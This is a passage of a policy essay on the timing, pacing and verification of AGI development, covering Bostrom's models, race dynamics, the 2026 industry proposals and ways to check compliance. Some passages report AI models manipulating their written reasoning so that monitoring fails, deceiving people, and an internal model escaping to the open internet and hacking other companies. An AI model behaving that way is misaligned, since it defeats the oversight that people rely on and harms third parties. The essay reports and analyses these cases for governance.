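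These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they also mean that life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide which risks to take. Bostrom's later models still measure outcomes by years of life, adjusted for quality and risk. If everyone dies, the families, work and society that would outlast a single person are lost too, and a sum of separate deaths doesn't count that loss.

### Counting future generations

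If we count everyone who might ever live, a few years' delay matters much less than whether humanity survives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. But waiting is also risky, because a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy humanity in the meantime.

Suppose a successful AGI would remove all other risks of extinction, and people want only to maximize humanity's chance of survival. If *h* is the yearly risk without AGI, they should launch when AGI's own risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *r*). With safety progress of 10% a year, this gives:

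| Yearly extinction risk without AGI | Highest risk worth taking at launch | Delay if AGI's risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

For the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's delay was 8 months. So people who agree about every fact can differ by decades on how long to wait because they disagree about whose lives count. But the longer delays assume that researchers could keep reducing the risk by a tenth every year for half a century, and that nobody else would launch in the meantime. If progress slowed, people should launch sooner and accept a higher risk.

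### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) imagines a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, but only by accepting a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs. The planner must decide how long to run it. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts a much larger total risk.

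An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a one-time gamble will make everyone richer if it succeeds and kill everyone if it fails. Suppose also that a year of life today is worth five times a year's consumption. As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Result if the gamble succeeds | Largest acceptable risk if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | 32% | 15% |
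| A thousand times richer | 58% | 17% |
| A thousand times richer and twice the life expectancy | 79% | 58% |

When γ is 2, becoming a thousand times richer is hardly better than becoming ten times richer, so even unlimited growth cannot justify a risk above 17%. Longer lives can justify a higher risk, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on whether AI improves medicine enough to lengthen lives than on how rich it makes people.

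In a later paper, Jones (2025) considers how much to spend on reducing the risk. In the same example, 40 more years of life are worth 200 years of consumption. A safety program that costs everyone 1% of a year's consumption is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 20,000, even if future generations are given no weight. The right budget depends on how much people value their lives and on how much risk each additional dollar removes, which is harder to estimate.

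Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he developed with Philip Trammell in a 2024 version, argues that faster growth can improve humanity's odds of survival, even if it increases the danger in the short run. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on protection. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period.

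To put invented numbers on this, suppose the period ends when incomes have quadrupled, and the risk of extinction until then is 0.2% a year:

| Growth rate | Length of the dangerous period | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 years | 0.2% | 87% |
| 4% | 35 years | 0.2% | 93% |
| 4% | 35 years | 0.4% | 87% |

Doubling the growth rate helps as long as it less than doubles the yearly risk. But AGI might also bring a one-time danger when people first build it, and Gan says that Trammell and Aschenbrenner count such dangers separately. In this example, faster growth lowers the risk by about six percentage points, which would not make up for a one-time 10% chance of extinction from AGI. The argument supports faster growth in general, but it supports rushing to AGI only if building it for the first time is fairly safe.

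### What customers would lose

A delay would also deprive people of AI services. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe on this path, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

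In one of Gan's policies, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, after a year's wait the company can do the original path's research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. Even if that safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet Gan's limits on danger and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose all the services they would have had in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years.

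If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, 7.5 months of it is enough to meet both limits, with a loss of 4.1% of the five-year value. If it is much less productive, no policy can meet both. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that the loss of services is small if safety research works at all well, and that the deaths in Bostrom's model are the more serious harm from delay.

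### Whether a pause would end

The harm would be far greater if a temporary pause became permanent. Nearly everyone alive today would die of causes that AGI might have prevented. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

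The second mechanism would cause a long delay, but not necessarily an endless one. Under Bostrom's formula with 10% safety progress, someone with 50 years left to live would still want to launch once the risk had fallen to about 15%. The pause would last forever only if research stopped reducing the risk, or if people refused to launch however small the risk became.

Bostrom thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company slows down by itself, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because no country could continue development and show that it was safe.

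A pause could be worthwhile even if it might become permanent. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years gives 910. If a permanent pause leaves people with their ordinary 40 years, waiting is still better unless the chance that the pause never ends is above 24%. With a starting risk of 20%, though, the best delay adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and even a one in 1,300 chance that the pause never ends would outweigh that gain. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the possibility of a permanent pause is therefore a strong argument against short delays when the risk is moderate, but a much weaker one when the risk is high.

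Ending a pause could also be dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI could advance suddenly once training resumed. At Gan's rate, computing power would grow sixteenfold in two years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until people around the world agreed to lift it. Such a pause would prevent a sudden jump but require much stricter controls, and anyone who opposed AGI could prolong it by withholding agreement.

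Bostrom describes plausible ways a pause could become permanent, but gives no historical cases. The US suspension of new food irradiation approvals did end, partly because research had continued during it. Governments could make a pause on AGI easier to end by allowing safety research to continue and by letting the pause expire unless they voted to renew it. Anyone who wanted to extend it would then have to argue for each renewal.

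## Slowing down when rivals may not

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that one planner decides when to launch AGI, but a real developer controls only its own work. If it stops, its rivals can hire its researchers, win over its customers and launch a similar system a few months later.

How much a developer's caution helps depends largely on how far ahead it is. Suppose the first AGI decides everyone's fate. The leading developer's system has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a rival six months behind is building one with a 20% risk. If the leader spends four months on safety work and cuts its risk to 7%, everyone is safer. If it stops for a year, the rival launches first and the risk is 20%. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly argues that a single company could pause immediately, but that doing so would mainly change who is in front.

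According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the top US AI companies, and that China is seldom more than a year behind them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can cause a disaster that a single developer would probably have avoided, even if none of them is trying to win a race. Suppose five developers could each launch a version of a dangerous AI system. Each tests its version carefully and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's judgment determines the outcome for everyone, a problem that Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

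| Arrangement | Chance that someone launches the dangerous system |
|---|---|
| One developer | 10% |
| Five developers | 41% |
| Five developers, one of which never launches | 34% |
| Five developers that each halve their error rate to 5% | 23% |
| Five developers that launch only if at least three judge the system safe | 0.9% |

One developer's restraint lowers the risk a little, but a rule that binds all five lowers it far more. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the vote would also block 0.9% of safe systems, which is a small loss if the danger is a catastrophe.

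These figures apply only if the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, the chance of a launch would be 10% with or without a vote.

### The "suicide region"

The curse needs only honest mistakes. Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes rivals who know that launching is a bad bet and do it anyway. Two companies or countries are racing to build AGI. The first to launch pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. The loser gets nothing. If the system is not safe, both sides suffer a loss *D*, whichever of them launched it. Their expected payoffs are:

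- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Each player therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be. But launching has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

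Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, launching it costs 10, and a disaster would cost each side 1,000. The suicide region then covers prizes from 12.5 to 262.5. With a prize of 100, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so each side would rather lead, although both would get 0 if neither launched. If a disaster would cost 10,000 and the prize is the same, the leader expects −1,930 and the follower −2,000. Leading is still better by 70, and the suicide region now extends to a prize of 2,512.5.

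In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one side holds back, the other will certainly launch. Let *r* be the chance that it does. In the first version of the example, holding back is worth −200*r* and launching is worth −130, so holding back is better if *r* is below 65%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10,000, holding back is better if *r* is below 96.5%. A worse disaster does deter both sides, unless each is almost sure the other will launch anyway.

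Tan recognizes that other models allow for restraint. In one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, both sides can stably agree to develop AGI safely if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model covers the decision to start a race, whereas the AGI race is already underway. But racers can still slow down if they come to believe that their rivals will too.

The incentive to race is stronger when each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose each puts its own system's chance of being safe at 80% and its rival's at 70%. At most one can be right about being safer, but to each, going first seems to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 if a disaster would cost 1,000. Tan calls this perceived benefit a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster and could justify launching a system with no commercial value.

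Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he opposes a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In an earlier essay on competition with China, Anthropic also argued that democracies must lead.

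### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to require a large deposit that a developer loses if it launches an unsafe system. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, the authorities would take the money as soon as a developer launched without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each side, which Tan admits is impossible if the disaster is global ruin. A smaller deposit can still help. With a prize of 100 and a disaster costing 1,000, the follower does better than the leader once the deposit exceeds 350.

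The other way is to share the prize, perhaps through a treaty that gives the loser part of the winner's profits. In the same example, the loser would have to receive about 44% to remove the incentive to go first. Sharing would make losing much less frightening, but if AGI gave the winner overwhelming power, the loser could not enforce the treaty.

Tan thinks that letting rivals verify each other's progress would calm the early stages of a race, since neither side would need to hurry if it knew the other was years away. Near the end, however, a country that learned through verification that it was about to lose might launch an unfinished system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

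### The argument from defense

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for protection against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, some agents may pursue their own goals, and AI may help someone engineer a pathogen. A country that stopped developing AI might be defenseless against one that continued.

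Pachocki accepts that people will need powerful AI for defense, but says this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He thinks no company has solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. This method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

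Defenders may also need time more than they need smarter AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that people struggled to patch them fast enough. In biology, the Institute for Progress expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and stockpiles.

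The argument from defense is strongest against a pause by one side. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the best US models by about eight months, and that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, those abilities triple in eight months. US defenders would lose their head start if the US alone paused for that long, but if everyone slowed down, they would keep it and have longer to use it.

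### Pausing and being able to pause

Anthropic's June essay calls for the ability to pause, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described it as urging a global pause. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause, and that it expected to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The difference matters if people are unsure whether a pause is necessary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that automated AI research will prove dangerous. A pause would gain 100 if it did and lose 30 if it didn't, and building the ability to pause costs 2. The expected values are:

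- Pause now: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = **−4**
- Build the ability, and pause only if the danger appears: 0.2 × 100 − 2 = **18**

The second option is better because it avoids an unnecessary pause. But if there were only a 50% chance that people would notice the danger in time, the option's value would fall to 8. If there were also a 50% chance that governments would impose a pause when there was no danger, it would fall to −4, the same as pausing now. The case for first building the ability to pause therefore depends on good detection and on institutions that would not misuse that ability.

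### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Between June and November 2026, AI companies, their employees and outside researchers made several proposals to slow down or prepare to do so. The Next Web reported the proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

| Month | Who | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Systems that would let developers verify a shared slowdown or pause |
| July | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
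| July | AI Futures Project | A delay of superintelligence until 2040 |
| September | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside each leading company, then common limits among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments |
| November | Amodei | Laws requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and limiting the speed of AI progress |
| November | Altman and Brockman | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they pass each one |

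The most specific proposal is Amodei's, made in November, for a speed limit on AI that builds AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days.

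If a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, a 14-day wait adds only 8% to that time. The wait matters more as AI research speeds up, because it would limit progress to 26 generations a year however fast the research became. A 90-day wait would limit it to four.

A company might get around the limit by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a major advance. It could also label its work as safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts. Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. Pachocki notes that training models on human feedback, one of the main advances in alignment, was closely tied to general progress in AI.

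### The Institute for Progress on if-then pacing

The Institute for Progress examined three claims behind the July statement: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that building the ability to pace AI is a good response. It found empirical support for the first, though how much automation would speed up AI is uncertain. The other two rest mostly on qualitative arguments. The institute does not think the evidence justifies slowing AI research now, but it thinks governments should prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures, such as a ban on data centers.

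It recommends measures that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. They do not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
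5. They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion lets people who disagree about the danger support the same policy. For example, the institute wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. This funding would be useful whether or not AI research becomes fully automated, because a government that uses AI needs people who understand it.

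*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute, describes the whole set as "low-regret", but some of the recommendations fit the criteria less well. Tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, for example, could give the US more time to deal with dangerous AI, but they also reduce sales. They might convince China that pacing is a way to keep it behind, although the institute also wants the two countries to develop safety guidelines together.

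If pacing becomes necessary, the institute proposes an if-then version. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research, protective technology or wider use of existing AI. Here is an invented example for a company with 100 units of computing power:

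| Use of computing power | Before the threshold | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 50 | 20 |
| Safety and protective technology | 10 | 30 |
| Customers and new applications | 40 | 50 |

This need not make AI progress slower than it is today. If automation made each unit of research five times as productive, the remaining 20 units would do as much as 100 did before, twice the output of the original 50.

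People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous may still agree on what would show that it had. Someone who expects AI never to reach such a threshold loses little by agreeing to it. Moving resources into wider use of AI could make other problems worse. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, companies that adopt AI faster will also displace workers faster. Moving resources into safety research and protective technology does not have this drawback.

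### Detecting the trigger

An if-then commitment works only if someone notices when its condition is met. Developers have most of the information, but they can miss serious problems. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent case in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

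Embedded evaluators would help with this. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to do the same. The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish measurements such as how often people review the work of AI researchers and how far their internal models are ahead of those they sell.

Altman and Brockman's limits would need a measure of overall capability. They suggest perplexity, an idea from Pachocki, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

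perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better predictions. Inspectors can use any new text for the test, so they won't run out of hard enough tasks.

In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

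The last and most serious objection is that a limit on perplexity alone could encourage a riskier way of building AI. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki himself warns that a model trained enough on very hard goals may learn to compromise its values to reach them.

Even with a good measure, officials might act too late. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months, and officials need eight months to confirm that a company has crossed a threshold and act on it. By then the capability will have quadrupled, so they should set the threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the capability would grow 256-fold in those eight months, and no practical threshold would be low enough. Officials would have to decide in advance what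 to do so that they could act within days.

### Verifying that rivals comply

Anthropic thinks limits on AI will be much harder to verify than those on nuclear weapons, because developers can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo, and the chips used for training also have many ordinary uses. A developer that secretly kept training during a pause could also take the lead.

Researchers are working on several ways to check how a rival uses its chips:

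- **Metering.** Devices in a data center record signs of activity, such as power use, that suggest what kind of work the chips are doing.
- **Secure chips.** Tamper-resistant parts of a chip confirm facts about its use without revealing the owner's secrets.
- **Spot checks.** Inspectors rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- **AI inspectors.** An AI system that both sides trust examines confidential records, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then erases its memory.

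None of these is ready to use, and the Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching others.

The institute warns that without such tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Governments can already tell whether a data center has shut down, but they can't easily tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Better tools would let them stop the forbidden training while still allowing data centers to serve customers. They would still need spies and satellites to look for undeclared data centers.

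The AI Futures Project's plan would require the longest period of verification. Delaying superintelligence until 2040 could mean holding it back for more than a decade, by the group's forecasts. If building it in 2028 would take a million chips, and better methods halved that number every year, building it in 2040 would take about 250. Inspectors can find a million chips, but probably not 250, so governments would also have to restrict the research that makes AI more efficient. A delay of a year or two would be much easier to enforce.

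### Using the time

If nobody uses the time, a pause only postpones the danger. This is why Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or act independently in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes that one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

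Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Parekh, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is small-scale evidence that extra time can improve security, but the number of problems fixed is weak evidence of whether the next model will share people's aims.

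The Institute for Progress would also use the time to build protective technology. It recommends using AI to find and repair flaws in the free software that much of the internet depends on, and to rewrite insecure programs in a safer programming language. It wants the US to spend $80 million a year on a system for detecting new pathogens, for example in wastewater. If society could better withstand cyberattacks and pandemics, governments could safely let AI become more powerful before having to slow it down.

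### Who could act

Companies can slow their own work, but Amodei notes that agreements between them are "legally challenging" without government support. One reason is that competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Governments could permit or require a common limit, though they may not want to.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. The Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January 2027, have made AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

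Governments have their own reasons to race. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An agency that relies on the most capable AI to attack its rivals may be reluctant to limit it.

International action would be harder still, but the US and China have taken a first step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Each country could use the hotline to warn the other of an accident, but not to check whether the other is keeping to a limit.

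### Broken promises and commercial motives

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in certain circumstances. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited this decision. A commitment is of little use if a company can cancel it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic can argue that a lone pause would only have given a rival the lead, but that was equally true when it made the promise.

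Anthropic's newer steps have the same weakness. According to Parekh, Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of competitive pressure. Race models would predict such a gap from a company that wants to be cautious but fears falling behind. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects could put everyone at risk.

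The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that Amodei should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September proposal, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. He says the plan would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already had, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

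Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government sends them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fifth as much as the employees nearby will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares this to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and would rather see regulators hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

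Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this. It would legally require evaluators and let the government stop a company from releasing or even training a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a rule can help Anthropic and still make everyone safer. But the government would have to pay the evaluators well, and probably bar them from joining the companies they inspect for several years. Liability would also help with smaller harms, but it cannot replace inspection when the harm might destroy the company or the courts.

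Other critics worry about concentrated power. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small companies but could make it harder for a newcomer to catch up with the leaders. Some opponents of an enforced worldwide pause fear that any authority strong enough to impose one could become a permanent tyranny. That danger is greater for a ban that lasts decades than for an if-then rule with narrow thresholds, published reasons and a fixed end date. A legislature could also require developers to post Tan's deposit before they reached a threshold, so that a company that broke its promise would lose money as well as trust.
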